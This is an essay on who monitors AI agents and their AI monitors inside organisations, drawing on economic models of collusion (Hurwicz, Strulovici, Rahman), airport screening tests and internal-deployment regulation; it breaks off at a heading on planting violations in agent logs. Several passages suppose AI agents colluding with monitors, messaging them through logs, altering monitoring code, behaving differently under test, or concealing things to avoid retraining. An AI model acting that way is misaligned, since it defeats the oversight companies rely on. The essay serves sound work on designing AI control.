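# Who monitors AI agents, and their monitors, inside an organisation

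## The question and the parties to it

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as code, files and networks. Some companies now let AI agents work on the same computer systems as their staff, and use other AI models to monitor the agents. This revives an old problem in politics and economics, which is that monitors may also cheat or become inattentive. They may therefore need monitors of their own, and those monitors may need monitoring too.

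### A line from a Roman satire

People usually refer to the problem with a line from Juvenal, a Roman satirist of the first and second centuries AD: *quis custodiet ipsos custodes?*, "who will guard the guards themselves?" They now quote it about police forces, spy agencies and governments, but Juvenal was writing about marital fidelity. The line comes from his sixth *Satire* (lines 347–348), a long attack on the women of Rome. Friends keep advising a husband to lock his wife in, and the speaker replies that she would need guards and that a clever wife would begin her affairs with them.

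It is uncertain whether Juvenal wrote the line. Many modern editors think somebody else inserted the three lines that contain it. In 1899 an Oxford undergraduate, E. O. Winstedt, found a medieval manuscript of the poem with thirty-four unfamiliar lines, including a fuller version of the same passage. Scholars have disagreed ever since about whether Juvenal wrote them. Sosin (2000), in *Ausonius' Juvenal and the Winstedt Fragment*, counts the poet and classicist A. E. Housman among the defenders, and notes that J. A. Willis rejected the lines in his 1997 edition without comment. Sosin's own evidence is that Ausonius, a fourth-century poet from Bordeaux, seems to echo the lines in a poem about his dead sister. If he does, they date from the fourth century or earlier, but that doesn't show that Juvenal wrote them.

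Unlike the familiar version, the fuller one includes the guards' reward. On the usual reading, the wife gives them sexual favours in return for keeping quiet about her affairs. The Latin adds that nobody mentions a shared crime. The guards then have something to hide too, so she hardly needs to keep rewarding them.

Some five centuries earlier, a character in Plato's *Republic* dismissed the worry. Socrates and Glaucon are designing a city protected by a class of guardians. Socrates says that guardians must not get drunk, since a guardian is the last person who should lose track of where he is, and Glaucon agrees that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. The economist Leonid Hurwicz, in his Nobel prize lecture *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), contrasted the two authors as the pessimist and the optimist.

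This makes Plato sound more trusting than he was. Glaucon's remark is about drink, and a few pages later Socrates worries a good deal. He wants the city to watch its future rulers from childhood, test them with hardship, fear and pleasure, and drop the ones who give way. He imagines sheepdogs so badly bred or so hungry that they attack the flock like wolves. Glaucon protests that the guardians' education has surely been a good one, but Socrates won't say that it has. So he forbids them private property beyond bare necessities, and any house or storeroom that others may not enter at will. They may not handle gold or silver, and their wage leaves nothing over at the end of the year. Socrates relies on selecting guardians carefully and then removing temptation and places to hide things, rather than on a second guard. Employers still use versions of all these measures.

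### A cashier, a supervisor and an owner

In a shop whose owner is away most days, a cashier takes the money, and a supervisor checks the till and reports to the owner. The owner is the *principal*, the person or body that the others work for and that sets the rules. The cashier is the *worker*, the human or AI whose work is being watched. Economists call the worker the "agent", which is confusing when discussing AI agents. The supervisor is the *monitor*, a person or system that observes work and reports on it. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) is an early economic treatment of layered organisations in these terms.

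Suppose the cashier cancels a £20 sale after the customer has left and keeps the cash. The supervisor notices, and can either report it or take £5 from the cashier and sign off the cancellation. Taking the money is *collusion*, an arrangement between monitor and monitored to hide misconduct from the principal. The owner might try to prevent it by paying the supervisor £10 for every theft he reports. But the cashier would lose his job if he were reported, so he may be willing to pay well over £20 for silence. To outbid him, the owner may have to pay more for the report than she lost in the theft. A generous bonus also gives the supervisor a reason to invent thefts.

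The worker can also bribe the supervisor earlier, before there is a finding to misreport. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) separates the standard case, in which supervisor and worker agree to misreport what the supervision found, from one in which the worker pays the supervisor to stop monitoring. The supervisor can then truthfully tell the owner that he saw nothing. From that report, the owner can't tell whether he was bribed, neglected to monitor without a bribe, or monitored and found nothing wrong.

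So she hires an area manager to check the supervisor. The area manager can also take money, or not bother to check, so somebody has to check the area manager too. This is the *regress of guards*, in which each guard needs another guard, without end. Hurwicz remarks that an infinity of guardians "is not usually available", and that the capacity for guarding may run out even if each guard looks after several people. He does not think the problem is hopeless, partly because some people in authority are honest on principle and can discourage misconduct by the guards below them.

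In a small shop, the chain of monitors ends with the owner, who can count the money herself and has no motive to steal from her own till. Most larger organisations have no one like her. Their principal may be a board that meets a few times a year and knows only what it reads in reports. The principal may also have its own reasons for leaving some things unexamined. For example, a supermarket that relabels old meat does not want a more thorough inspector, and its customers would want someone to monitor the owner too.

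### Staff and AI agents on the same systems

Suppose a company keeps its code, accounts and customer records on shared computers. Its *perimeter* is the boundary around the systems and premises that only admitted people and programs can use. An *insider* is a person or AI agent with legitimate access inside the perimeter. An engineer asks an AI agent to repair a fault in the billing program. The agent reads the code, changes it, runs it, and may call on a second agent to test the repair. Later an *AI monitor*, an AI model that reads records of what AI agents did and flags suspicious cases, checks the log, and a security officer reviews what it flagged. In general, people can monitor other people or AIs, and AIs can monitor people or other AIs.

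| Monitor | Worker | Everyday example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human | Human | A supervisor compares a cashier's till with the day's receipts |
| Human | AI | A programmer reads an AI agent's changes before they go into the company's software |
| AI | AI | An AI monitor flags an AI agent that copied files to an outside server |
| AI | Human | An AI model flags a bank clerk who opens the accounts of people he does not serve |

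In practice the pairs overlap. A member of staff writes the instructions for the AI model that monitors the staff. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that an AI company's employees may be able to alter the standing instructions and behavioural guidelines of a system the company uses internally. An employee with the right permissions could make such a system cause harm, deliberately or through a badly written instruction. The clerk's counterpart in such a company might therefore be the person who decides what the model looks for. AI agents can be in a similar position. Kwon and Casper describe systems that can call on other AI systems and modify the code those systems depend on. An agent with that much access could, at least in principle, change the program that monitors it.

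### When the insider is software

An AI agent may run hundreds of commands while the engineer who started it is at lunch, and a company can run a hundred copies at once. One person can't keep up with reading all of that, so the company either reads a sample or has another machine read it. Copies of an agent are also less independent of each other than human employees are. When a cashier steals, a colleague may notice and object, but a bad habit in one copy of an agent is probably present in the others too.

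An agent often works under the account of the employee who started it, with her passwords and permissions. The log then lists the agent's actions under her name, though she may never have heard of them. It also allows an employee who did take a file to blame the agent. Giving each agent its own account would help prevent this confusion, just as shops give each cashier a separate drawer.

The monitor and the agent may also come from the same developer, or be two copies of one model with different instructions. The monitor may then share the agent's blind spots, and a document that misleads one may mislead the other. Two copies could both judge a harmful act to be harmless, which would leave the principal as badly informed as the collusion in the shop did, without any arrangement between them. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens.

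A cashier stays honest largely because he could lose his wage, his reference or, in a bad case, his liberty. An AI agent draws no wage and can't be jailed. Its developer can switch it off or retrain it, but it isn't obvious whether that prospect restrains a model or gives it a reason to conceal things. The owner's sums about bribes and bonuses also have no clear counterpart. The nearest is training, in which a developer shapes a model's later behaviour by rewarding some outputs and penalising others, though this is much less direct than a promise of £10 per theft.

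An AI monitor is much easier to test than a person in one respect, because a developer can repeat a test on fresh copies that don't remember the previous rounds. Plato's city could frighten a boy only so many times before he worked out that he was being tested. A developer can show the monitor the same staged theft a thousand times, then change one detail and run it again, counting how often it raises the alarm. The count is informative only if the model behaves in the test as it does at work, which it may not do if it can tell the two apart. The count also goes out of date, because the monitor may change after the test. Kwon and Casper note that systems in use inside a company can keep changing, through further training on the company's data and new connections to other tools, in steps that each look minor.

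### Internal use

*Internal use* is an AI developer's use of its own models, often unreleased ones, in its own work. Kwon and Casper call this "internal deployment" and define it as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that develops it. They distinguish it from development, when the system is not yet operational. A model in internal use is already doing real work, and possibly a lot of it. Kwon and Casper cite Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, who estimates that AI writes about 90% of the company's internal code. This is the company's own estimate and doesn't measure how many decisions AI makes, but it gives some idea of how much there is to monitor.

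Such a model can have access that no customer would get. It may read the company's private code, write to its experimental code, start training new models and call on other AI systems. It may also have fewer safeguards. Developers usually train the public version to refuse harmful requests and put filters around it, but for research they often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. They do so because the users are employees rather than anonymous strangers, and because the company controls the environment the model runs in. This is reasonable up to a point, but it means that the company relaxes its precautions where access is widest because it trusts its insiders.

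When a company sells an AI product, customers complain about it, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors take it apart. When only the company's own staff and agents use a model, outsiders get none of this information and depend on what the company chooses to disclose. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where the American regulator keeps inspectors on site with live monitoring data, and with medicines, where companies must submit trial protocols and results before and during testing. Most duties under AI law begin when a company releases a model, and the laws that cover internal use have gaps. Under one bill before the US Congress, as Kwon and Casper read it, a company could run a highly capable model in-house for years in breach of its duties, and the regulator would find out only if an employee spoke up or the company eventually released the model.

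## Hurwicz and Strulovici: guards who guard one another

The shop's owner could not solve the problem by hiring more monitors, because each new one could also take a bribe or stop checking. Hurwicz, who shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for work on designing rules and institutions, thought that guards could often keep one another honest. Strulovici (2021) proved in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* that they can't under certain conditions, so whether Hurwicz was right depends partly on how often those conditions hold.

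### The true game

Economists describe a situation like the shop's as a game, in which each player chooses a strategy and the choices together produce an outcome. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only his own. Suppose the cashier gets a £10 bonus when his evening count is right, and the supervisor prefers checking the count in the evening to coming in early. Careful counting and evening checks are then a Nash equilibrium, because neither man gains by switching.

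Hurwicz disagreed with some economists' claim that an equilibrium like this enforces itself, because the argument considers only the strategies that the rules allow. The cashier can also cancel a sale and pocket £20, and the supervisor can take £5 to overlook it. Hurwicz called these strategies illegal, and the game that contains both legal and illegal strategies the "true game". In the true game, counting carefully is still better than counting carelessly, but stealing may be better than either.

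The usual argument also assumes that somebody will deliver what the rules promise. The cashier counts carefully to earn his bonus, so someone has to find the money and confirm that he earned it. Hurwicz called this wider job "implementation". His example is Social Security, where an agency has to verify each applicant's claim and collect the funds, as well as stop people from cheating.

For Hurwicz, enforcement succeeds when the true game makes illegal strategies less attractive than legal ones. A strict version would require every illegal strategy to do worse than some legal one, for every player. He thought this too demanding, because a normally law-abiding person may gain nothing by obeying when everyone else is cheating. He preferred a weaker standard, under which rules are successfully implemented when the equilibria of the true game give the outcomes the rules' designers wanted.

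Suppose a reported theft costs the cashier £60 in lost wages. If the supervisor reports half of all thefts, stealing £20 costs the cashier £30 on average, so he is better off honest. If the supervisor takes bribes and reports only one theft in ten, stealing costs the cashier £6 on average. The cashier's honesty therefore depends on the supervisor's, and the supervisor is also a player in the true game.

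### Hurwicz's ways out of the regress

Some barriers need no guard. Hurwicz mentions car parks with devices that slash the tyres of drivers who leave by the wrong exit, and tribes in Washington State that left a culprit without a boat on an island too far out to swim back from. He thought such devices were perhaps the least important of his answers. A company's equivalent might be a computer with no network connection, so that an AI agent on it can't send anything out. The person who decides which computers to connect would still need watching.

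Hurwicz put more weight on "intervenors", his word for guardians whose own standards rule out corruption and who can discourage it in others. An intervenor needs power, money, charisma or public respect to do this, so an honest night watchman whom everybody ignores would not qualify. Hurwicz thought intervenors existed but were rare, and gave certain judges as examples.

Elections can help where there are no intervenors. Suppose police officers take bribes and their supervisors do too. If the supervisors hold elected office, voters can vote them out, and have a reason to because the crime hurts voters. The chain of guards then ends with the voters. But employees don't usually elect their head of security, so elections mostly affect a private company through the laws that politicians pass.

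Ambition can also lead officials to enforce the rules. Hurwicz describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage further up. Some higher judicial officials, none of them elected, arranged a sting operation. The arrests helped their careers and protected them from blame, so they had selfish reasons to act honestly. We can't tell from one anecdote about an unnamed agency how often this happens. Hurwicz himself noted that nobody ever enforced Prohibition effectively.

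Finally, he suggested bending the chain into a circle. Guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3. Strulovici restates this with a worker A, whose work B monitors. C monitors B's monitoring, and A monitors C's monitoring of B. Three people are then enough for everyone to be watched.

Hurwicz gave the circle only a few lines. He said it works if "watching" someone is enough to make that person truthful, but a sceptic would mainly dispute that assumption. Strulovici (2020) objects in *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?* that Hurwicz never analysed the circle formally and left out corruption between the monitors. Suppose a cashier steals £20 and the supervisor notices. A bookkeeper can report the supervisor for keeping quiet, but the bookkeeper's own record depends on what the cashier says about her. The easiest course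 is for all three to share the £20 and report that nothing is wrong.

### A chain with a new monitor at every link

Real organisations rarely let people monitor their own monitors, even indirectly, so Strulovici studies a chain instead. It begins with someone who may commit a crime and a monitor who chooses whether to make the effort of investigating him. If the suspect is guilty, an investigation finds proof with probability λ (lambda). The monitor then either accuses the suspect, with or without proof, or announces that he found nothing, which ends the game. Each accusation brings in a new monitor, who can investigate whether the previous one had proof and accuse him if he didn't, and so on without end. An accusation earns the accuser a reward and brings the accused a fine.

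Strulovici makes four assumptions about these people and their stakes:

- The monitors have no ethical motives. They care about money and effort, and a pound is worth the same to each of them however much he already has.
- They form a chain, in which each monitor checks the one before.
- Any two neighbours can strike a deal. A monitor who discovers wrongdoing can hide it in return for a payment.
- Rewards and punishments have an upper limit.

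Strulovici shows that if investigations sometimes fail to find proof, no monitor in the chain ever investigates and reports honestly, so his answer to who will guard the guardians is "no one".

The proof starts from the supervisor's two temptations in the shop, selling silence and inventing thefts. His reward for reporting a theft must be at least as large as the fine the culprit would escape, or the culprit could outbid it with a bribe. But the supervisor could also earn that reward by inventing a theft, so the fine he expects for doing so must be at least as large as the reward. Since the next monitor will miss some invented thefts, the actual fine must be larger than the reward. The supervisor would pay up to that larger fine to escape it, so the next monitor needs an even larger reward.

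Let *R*ₙ be the reward of the *n*th monitor, *P*ₙ the fine he pays if the next monitor accuses him, and *s* the chance that an unfounded accusation leads to that fine. Then *R*ₙ₊₁ ≥ *P*ₙ ≥ *R*ₙ/*s*, so if *s* is below 1, the rewards grow at every link. The principal can't avoid this by having the next monitor accuse everybody. That would make *s* equal to 1, but honest and dishonest monitors would then be fined alike, and nobody would have a reason to investigate. Strulovici shows that each monitor must investigate honestly with at least some minimum probability, or the one before him won't investigate. Because honest investigations sometimes miss things, *s* stays below 1 by a fixed margin and the growth never tapers off.

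The following figures are illustrative and do not come from Strulovici. In this example, the next monitor always investigates, catches an unfounded accusation half the time and never makes one himself. The figures exclude the cost of investigating.

| Monitor | Fine on the person checked | Smallest reward that outbids a bribe | Smallest fine that deters an invented report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
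| Supervisor, checking the cashier | £100 | £100 | £200 |
| Area manager, checking the supervisor | £200 | £200 | £400 |
| Auditor, checking the area manager | £400 | £400 | £800 |

The owner can't leave the auditor unchecked. The auditor would otherwise accuse the area manager whatever she had done, because an accusation earns him £400. The area manager and the supervisor would then gain nothing from honest work. If the owner keeps adding monitors, the tenth needs a reward of £51,200 and the twentieth more than £52 million. Eventually the owner can't pay the next monitor, and the incentive to work honestly then fails at every link back to the first.

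The result is less alarming when detection is good, and the proof doesn't apply when detection is perfect. If the next monitor catches 99% of unfounded accusations, the reward in this illustration takes about seventy links to double, and the game gets that far only if dozens of monitors in a row accuse one another. In theory, a failure at a remote link still makes the first link fail, because every monitor works out what the later ones would do. But a real supervisor seems unlikely to reason through seventy links before deciding whether to check a till.

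In the basic model, the game also ends when a monitor says he found nothing, so nobody checks whether he was right. Strulovici sketches a version in which the next monitor investigates those reports too. The stakes then have to grow without limit only if the chance of catching an unfounded accusation and the chance of catching neglect or a cover-up add up to less than one. If a company catches each of them 60% of the time, this version proves neither that its monitoring fails nor that it works. A company that keeps its AI monitor's logs can recheck the cases the monitor didn't flag as well as the ones it did, so this more favorable version may apply to it.

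### One monitor whom the others believe

Assuming that monitors have no ethical motives rules out Hurwicz's intervenors. The two economists' views are still closer than they seem, because Strulovici takes his result to show how much institutions depend on ethical behaviour. Hurwicz believed that ethical guardians exist but argued that institutions can sometimes work without them.

In the 2020 paper, Strulovici uses a doping test to explain what an honest monitor adds. One laboratory tests an athlete's first blood sample. If the result is positive, a second laboratory tests the only other sample. No blood is then left for anyone to contradict the second laboratory, so it can report whatever suits it. Comparing the two reports therefore gives the first laboratory no reason to be honest either.

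Now suppose everyone believes that the second laboratory is honest. The sports authority can then punish the first laboratory whenever the two laboratories' results differ, which gives the first laboratory a reason to do the test properly. This may work even if the belief is mistaken, although the second laboratory's own report is then worthless. But an honest laboratory that nobody trusts does little good, because the authority can't use its report to discipline anyone else.

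An AI monitor doesn't fit the assumption about motives well. Its developer may have trained it to report truthfully, which would give it something like an intervenor's character. The training may also have failed, or left the model with some other aim that no reward could persuade it to give up. People need to be able to tell which of these happened, because an AI monitor can help keep the rest of the chain honest only if the others in the chain have good reason to expect it to report what it finds.

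### Evidence that others can examine again

The second laboratory could lie because no blood was left to test, but a mathematical proof can be checked any number of times. Strulovici shows that when evidence can be rechecked in this way, monitors without ethical motives can work honestly if they are paid suitably. Each monitor gets a reward if later findings support his report and a penalty if they don't. A report that contradicts a strong existing belief brings a large reward if it proves right and only a mild penalty if it doesn't. Monitors keep working until the evidence for one conclusion is strong enough.

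A large but limited supply of evidence is not enough to keep the laboratories honest. With a thousand blood samples, the laboratory that tests the last one has no reason to be honest, so the one before it has none either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier laboratory, back to the first. Strulovici calls this a paradox because the prospect of running out of samples stops the laboratories from testing any, so the samples never run out.

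The log of an AI agent's actions is more like the proof than the blood, because any number of monitors can read it and a company can always pay for another reading. But the evidence can still run out if an agent or an employee can delete entries. Repeated readings also help less when the monitors tend to miss the same things. In Strulovici's worked example, each investigator who does the work gets a new piece of evidence, and one investigator's bad luck doesn't make the next one's more likely. Copies of one AI model share blind spots, so when one copy misses something, the next may be more likely to miss it too.

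### Making a bribe harder to arrange

It is a strong assumption that neighbours can always strike a deal, and a principal can make such deals harder. In *Making Corruption Harder*, Ortner and Chassang (2017) study an owner who keeps the monitor's incentives secret from the worker. In their model, a worker gains from a crime and faces a penalty if the monitor reports it. The monitor can destroy the evidence in exchange for a bribe. The owner discovers a false report with some probability and then fires the monitor, who loses her wage.

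Suppose the crime is worth £50, the penalty is £100 and the owner discovers half of all false reports. If every monitor earns the same wage, it has to be £100. She then expects to lose £50 by lying, so a bribe has to be at least £50, which uses up the worker's whole gain. (The model sets what the monitor could earn elsewhere at zero, so this wage is really a premium over her next best job.)

The owner could instead toss a coin for each monitor, paying £100 on heads and nothing on tails, without telling the worker the result. If the worker offers a small bribe, half the monitors accept it, but the other half report him, which costs him £50 on average. If he offers £50 to be safe, he again spends his whole gain. Either way he doesn't profit from the crime, and the average wage has halved to £50. With the best possible spread of wages, it falls to about £31.

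Ortner and Chassang compare varying monitors' pay to Ampscam, a New York police operation in which officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them. Contractors could no longer tell which inspectors would take a small bribe. The owner can get the same effect by varying how closely she checks each monitor instead. This is fairer, since an honest monitor loses nothing from closer checks. A company could do this with AI monitors by varying how often a person rechecks their verdicts and keeping the schedule secret from the agents.

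Keeping wages secret doesn't always help. Monitors already differ in how large a bribe it would take to corrupt them, and the worker doesn't know the amount for any given monitor. Ortner and Chassang show that equal wages are better if few monitors would take a small bribe but many more would take a somewhat larger one, because cutting some wages then makes more monitors willing to take a bribe than raising other wages dissuades. Their scheme also fails if monitors can prove to workers what they earn.

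An owner can't easily judge such a policy by counting reports, because more reports might mean more crime or fewer bribes. Ortner and Chassang suggest comparing monitors who already have different incentives and face the same pool of workers. If the owner moves slightly towards the incentives that produce more reports, crime should fall. This holds only if the change doesn't itself alter people's behaviour, for instance by making monitors feel cheated.

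Lleonart-Anguix (2026), in *Essays on Organizational Design, Digital Platforms, and Media Economics*, models a firm that assigns two independent supervisors to the same worker. The worker has to bribe both, so the firm can pay each supervisor less to stay honest, and the saving can exceed the cost of the extra supervisor. The supervisors may also collude with each other, which limits what the firm gains from paying one to expose the other.

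There is field evidence that acquaintance matters. Vannutelli (2024), in *From lapdogs to watchdogs*, studies a reform that assigned auditors to municipalities at random, which broke their connections with the mayors. The municipalities' finances improved, mainly because they raised more tax. The improvement was larger where the risk of collusion had been higher before the reform, as one would expect if auditors and mayors had been making deals.

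Workers can also silence a monitor with threats. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2013), in *Corruption, Intimidation and Whistleblowing*, consider a worker who will retaliate against a likely informer. If the owner inspects the till only after the supervisor complains, the cashier can infer from an inspection that the supervisor complained. They conclude that the owner must weaken the link between reports and her response, for example by also inspecting when nobody has complained.

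These schemes make collusion more expensive, but they don't end the regress. In Ortner and Chassang's model, the owner learns of false reports through accounting discrepancies, random rechecks and tips, and somebody honest has to do the rechecking.

To make a deal with an AI monitor, an AI agent would need something to offer, a way to offer it, and some assurance that the monitor would keep its side of the deal. A developer can remove some of what a deal needs by letting the monitor read the agent's log but never reply to the agent. The agent can still write messages to the monitor in the log.

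### Discipline among peers

*Peer discipline and incentives within groups* (Levine and Modica, 2016) models the circle formally, which Hurwicz did not do. The members of a group agree on a rule, such as contributing to a common fund. Each then audits the neighbour on one side, as if seated around a table. In the first round, the auditor looks for signs that the neighbour broke the rule, and in later rounds for signs that the neighbour skipped his own audit. A bad sign leads to punishment.

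The rounds can't have a fixed end. If everyone knew which round was the last, nobody would do that audit, since nobody would check it. The audit in the round before would then go unchecked too, so nobody would do that one either, and so on back to the first. Levine and Modica therefore make it random whether each round is followed by another.

Suppose a punishment costs a member £100, an audit costs him £5, and skipping the audit raises his chance of a bad sign by 20 percentage points. If another round is certain, skipping saves him £5 and costs him £20 on average. If another round follows only a quarter of the time, the average cost falls to £5, so he still gains nothing by skipping. The punishment must be large enough to deter people from breaking the original rule, but it can stay at £100 in every round, whereas the rewards in Strulovici's chain had to keep growing.

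By contrast, members of this group don't sell one another clean reports. Levine and Modica consider what happens if the whole group can meet again once everyone has contributed. The audits would then burden the members without benefiting them, so they would agree to cancel them. Because everyone can foresee this, nobody has a reason to contribute in the first place. Peer discipline works only if meeting again would burden the members more than the remaining audits and punishments. Levine and Modica suggest, as an extreme case, that everyone smash their phones at the end of the first meeting. Copies of an AI agent that share a message channel could meet again in seconds, so a company that wanted them to audit one another would have to restrict that channel.

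Levine and Modica developed their theory for groups that act in their own interest, such as unions, farm lobbies and criminal gangs. The theory includes no one in the shop owner's position. Her staff could use the same circle to make sure that everyone contributes to the work, or to make sure that nobody tells her about thefts from the till.

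## Rahman's contract: testing the monitor with planted faults

The shop's owner can also check the supervisor's work herself. One evening she takes £20 out of the till before he counts it and sees whether he reports the shortage. This is a *planted test*, a violation the principal stages to see whether the monitor reports it. The economist David Rahman, in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012), showed how to tie a monitor's pay to such tests, so that the monitor has a reason to check even though nobody can see whether he does.

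### Why a monitor stops looking

Counting the till takes effort, and the supervisor does it alone in a back room. If the cashier never steals, every count comes out right, and the supervisor soon sees no reason to keep counting and starts writing "all well" without opening the till. Once the cashier works that out, he can steal safely and no longer has a reason to stay honest.

The usual ways of paying the supervisor don't help. A flat wage gives him no reason to lie, but also no reason to count. A bonus for every reported shortage would again tempt him to invent shortages, and a bonus for every clean report would lead him to write those without counting. Alchian and Demsetz, the economists who raised the problem in 1972, proposed making the monitor the owner, who keeps whatever is left after paying wages. Rahman objects that such an owner would gain by understating how hard his staff worked,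 because he pays their wages himself.

In the 2010 working version of his article, Rahman begins with a restaurant owner called Ann, who sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays her employee Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. Bob can't tell which report will earn him his wage unless he counts the money.

In the formal model, the principal plants a fault by occasionally and secretly telling the worker, Friday, to shirk. The principal pays the monitor, Robinson, only if his report matches the instruction Friday received. The principal already knows the answer, so Robinson faces what Rahman calls a "trick question".

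### The reward and the fine

Suppose, for illustration, that counting costs the supervisor £1 worth of effort and the owner plants a shortage on 10% of evenings. She pays him a reward when he reports a planted shortage and fines him when he reports a shortage that doesn't exist.

The supervisor could skip the count and always write "all well", which earns him nothing. Counting costs him £1 of effort every evening and earns the reward on one evening in ten, so the reward must be at least £1/0.1 = £10 for him not to lose money by counting. He could also report a shortage every evening without counting. He would then collect the same rewards and save the £1 of effort, but pay the fine on nine evenings in ten. The fine must therefore be at least £1/0.9, about £1.11, or he would earn more this way than by counting.

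| What the supervisor does | Planted shortage (10% of evenings) | No shortage (90% of evenings) | Average per evening, after effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counts and reports truthfully | Gets £10 | Gets nothing | £0 |
| Writes "all well" without counting | Gets nothing | Gets nothing | £0 |
| Reports a shortage without counting | Gets £10 | Pays £1.11 | £0 |

At these minimum amounts, the supervisor has no reason to prefer one option over another. But with a reward of £12 and a fine of £2, on average he earns 20p an evening by counting, earns nothing by staying silent and loses 60p by accusing blindly.

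Rahman's own contract has no fines. With the same numbers, it would pay the supervisor £10 for correctly reporting a shortage and £1.11 for correctly reporting that nothing is wrong. A false accusation still costs him £1.11, because he gives up that second payment, so his incentives are the same as with fines. The owner pays about £1 more per evening than with fines.

In a real shop, the contract would penalise a supervisor who reported a real theft on an evening when the owner had planted no shortage. This doesn't come up in Rahman's model, where the worker follows his instructions and the only faults are planted ones. A real owner would have to investigate every unexpected report before fining anyone.

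### Virtual enforcement

Counting a till produces nothing, so ideally the cashier would always be honest and the supervisor would never have to count. The owner can get close to this ideal, but not reach it, by planting shortages more rarely and asking the supervisor to count on only some evenings. Rahman calls a pattern of behaviour *virtually enforceable* if the principal can write contracts that bring people as close to it as she likes.

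The closer she gets, the larger the individual payments become. If she plants a shortage in one count out of 100, the reward has to be at least £100, and for one in 1,000 it has to be £1,000. The average cost per count stays at £1, since she pays the larger rewards less often. The cashier's bonus also has to grow as the supervisor counts less often. If honest work costs him £1 a day in effort and the supervisor counts one day in 20, he needs a £20 bonus for each clean count. Most employers can't pay a supervisor £1,000 for noticing a missing £20 note. If the owner will pay at most £50 for a report, she has to plant a shortage in at least one count out of 50.

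Strulovici's chain also faced a limit on payments, but its rewards had to grow because each monitor needed another to judge him. In Rahman's contract, the owner can judge the supervisor's answer herself because she set the question.

Rahman proves that a pattern of behaviour is virtually enforceable, whatever people's preferences, exactly when every way of disobeying it is detectable. Disobedience is detectable if, under some instructions the principal could give, it would change how often she sees each kind of report. Different instructions can expose different supervisors, since a planted shortage exposes one who always writes "all well" and an ordinary evening exposes one who always accuses. The condition can fail on the worker's side. In one of Rahman's examples, Friday can play solitaire, which looks exactly like work to Robinson, so no contract can get him to work. An AI agent's misconduct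 would be undetectable in the same way if it left no trace in anything the monitor can read.

Rahman's condition deals with the regress of guards by not requiring the principal to detect every departure from *monitoring*. Suppose the supervisor weighs the coins instead of counting them. If weighing would produce the same reports as counting, whatever the cashier did, it catches theft just as well, and the owner has no reason to mind. If the reports would differ, she can design a test that exposes the switch. The same argument applies if he then finds a shortcut for weighing. Because he has only a limited number of methods to choose from, he eventually reaches one that still catches theft and that he gains nothing by abandoning.

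Everyone therefore has to trust the owner. She could take £20, hear the supervisor report it, and then, to save the £10, deny having touched the till. Rahman assumes that she keeps her promises and that her secret instructions can be proved afterwards. In a shop, she might leave each evening's written plan in a sealed envelope.

### When the secret gets out

If Friday tells Robinson what the principal asked him to do, the contract fails. Robinson can give the right answer without looking, and Friday can shirk on the days when he should work. Rahman calls this a notable weakness. He points out that Robinson needn't believe Friday, and he gives a version of the payments under which Friday is at least as well off lying to Robinson as telling him the truth. But he finds no way to stop Robinson from buying the information when there are only these two people. He thinks that with a second worker,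 the payments could be designed to prevent such deals.

Something similar happened at San Francisco airport, where a private company, Covenant Aviation Security, screens passengers for the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the US agency responsible for airport security. Undercover testers regularly tried to carry forbidden items through. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that staff had tracked the testers on surveillance cameras and radioed their descriptions to the checkpoints. The screeners would therefore have looked most alert while they were being tested. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US airport officials cheated on screening tests*, this compromised nearly a year's worth of tests. Gene Bencomo, a former Covenant employee, made the allegation in February 2005, as AviationPros reported, and the inspector general confirmed it in October 2006.

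The inspector general's own tests leaked too. In April 2006 his staff began testing access controls at airports. DHS OIG (2009) found that within days a TSA email had revealed their method and a physical description of one of the testers.

### Fictitious weapons in real luggage

An airport can avoid most of these leaks by using software to plant the fault. *Threat image projection* inserts X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the X-ray images of passengers' bags. The US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing it at checkpoints in 2000, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000), and many airports now use it. When a screener sees something suspicious and presses a button, the screen immediately shows whether the software inserted the item. If it did, the screener inspects the bag again without the inserted image. Otherwise, staff search the bag,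 so nobody mistakes a report of a real weapon for a false accusation.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) covers four years of results from one European airport. The software planted almost 1.2 million images, in about 3% of bags, and 728 screeners responded to them. The researchers compared the screeners' scores with the results of about 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to bring real prohibited items through in their baggage. The screeners found 79% of those items. Screeners who did better on the planted images also did better on the real items. A score one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical gap between a screener's score and the average) went with nearly 1.5 times the odds of finding a real item, equivalent to finding about 85% of items instead of 79%.

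The scores are useful for comparing screeners, but they overstate how many real weapons a screener would find, because the planted images were easier on average. The scores also rose over the four years. The screeners may have improved or may have learned to recognise the planted images, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

Judging one person also takes many tests. Buser and colleagues needed about 100 images per screener for a rough comparison. Psychologists recommend a more reliable measure when a score has consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining. That took between 159 and 324 images, depending on the half-year, and in the last half-year four out of five screeners had seen too few.

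This airport's system applied only half of Rahman's contract. It recorded which planted weapons each screener found and missed, but it couldn't count false alarms, because screeners also reject bags for large bottles and forgotten laptops. A screener who rejected every bag would have scored 100%, although the resulting queue would probably have revealed what he was doing.

Planted images may also keep screeners alert, since people are worse at spotting things they rarely see. Buser and colleagues measured how well the images predict screeners' performance, but didn't test whether the images improve it.

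Somebody also has to act on the results. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, says that American airport screeners must retrain if they find less than a secret percentage of planted images in a month. But GAO also had to recommend that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) collect complete results from its airports and analyse them nationally. More recently, undercover investigators found serious weaknesses at checkpoints. *A security warning, buried*, by CBS News, reported that the TSA still hadn't responded five months later.

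### Planting violations in an agent's log

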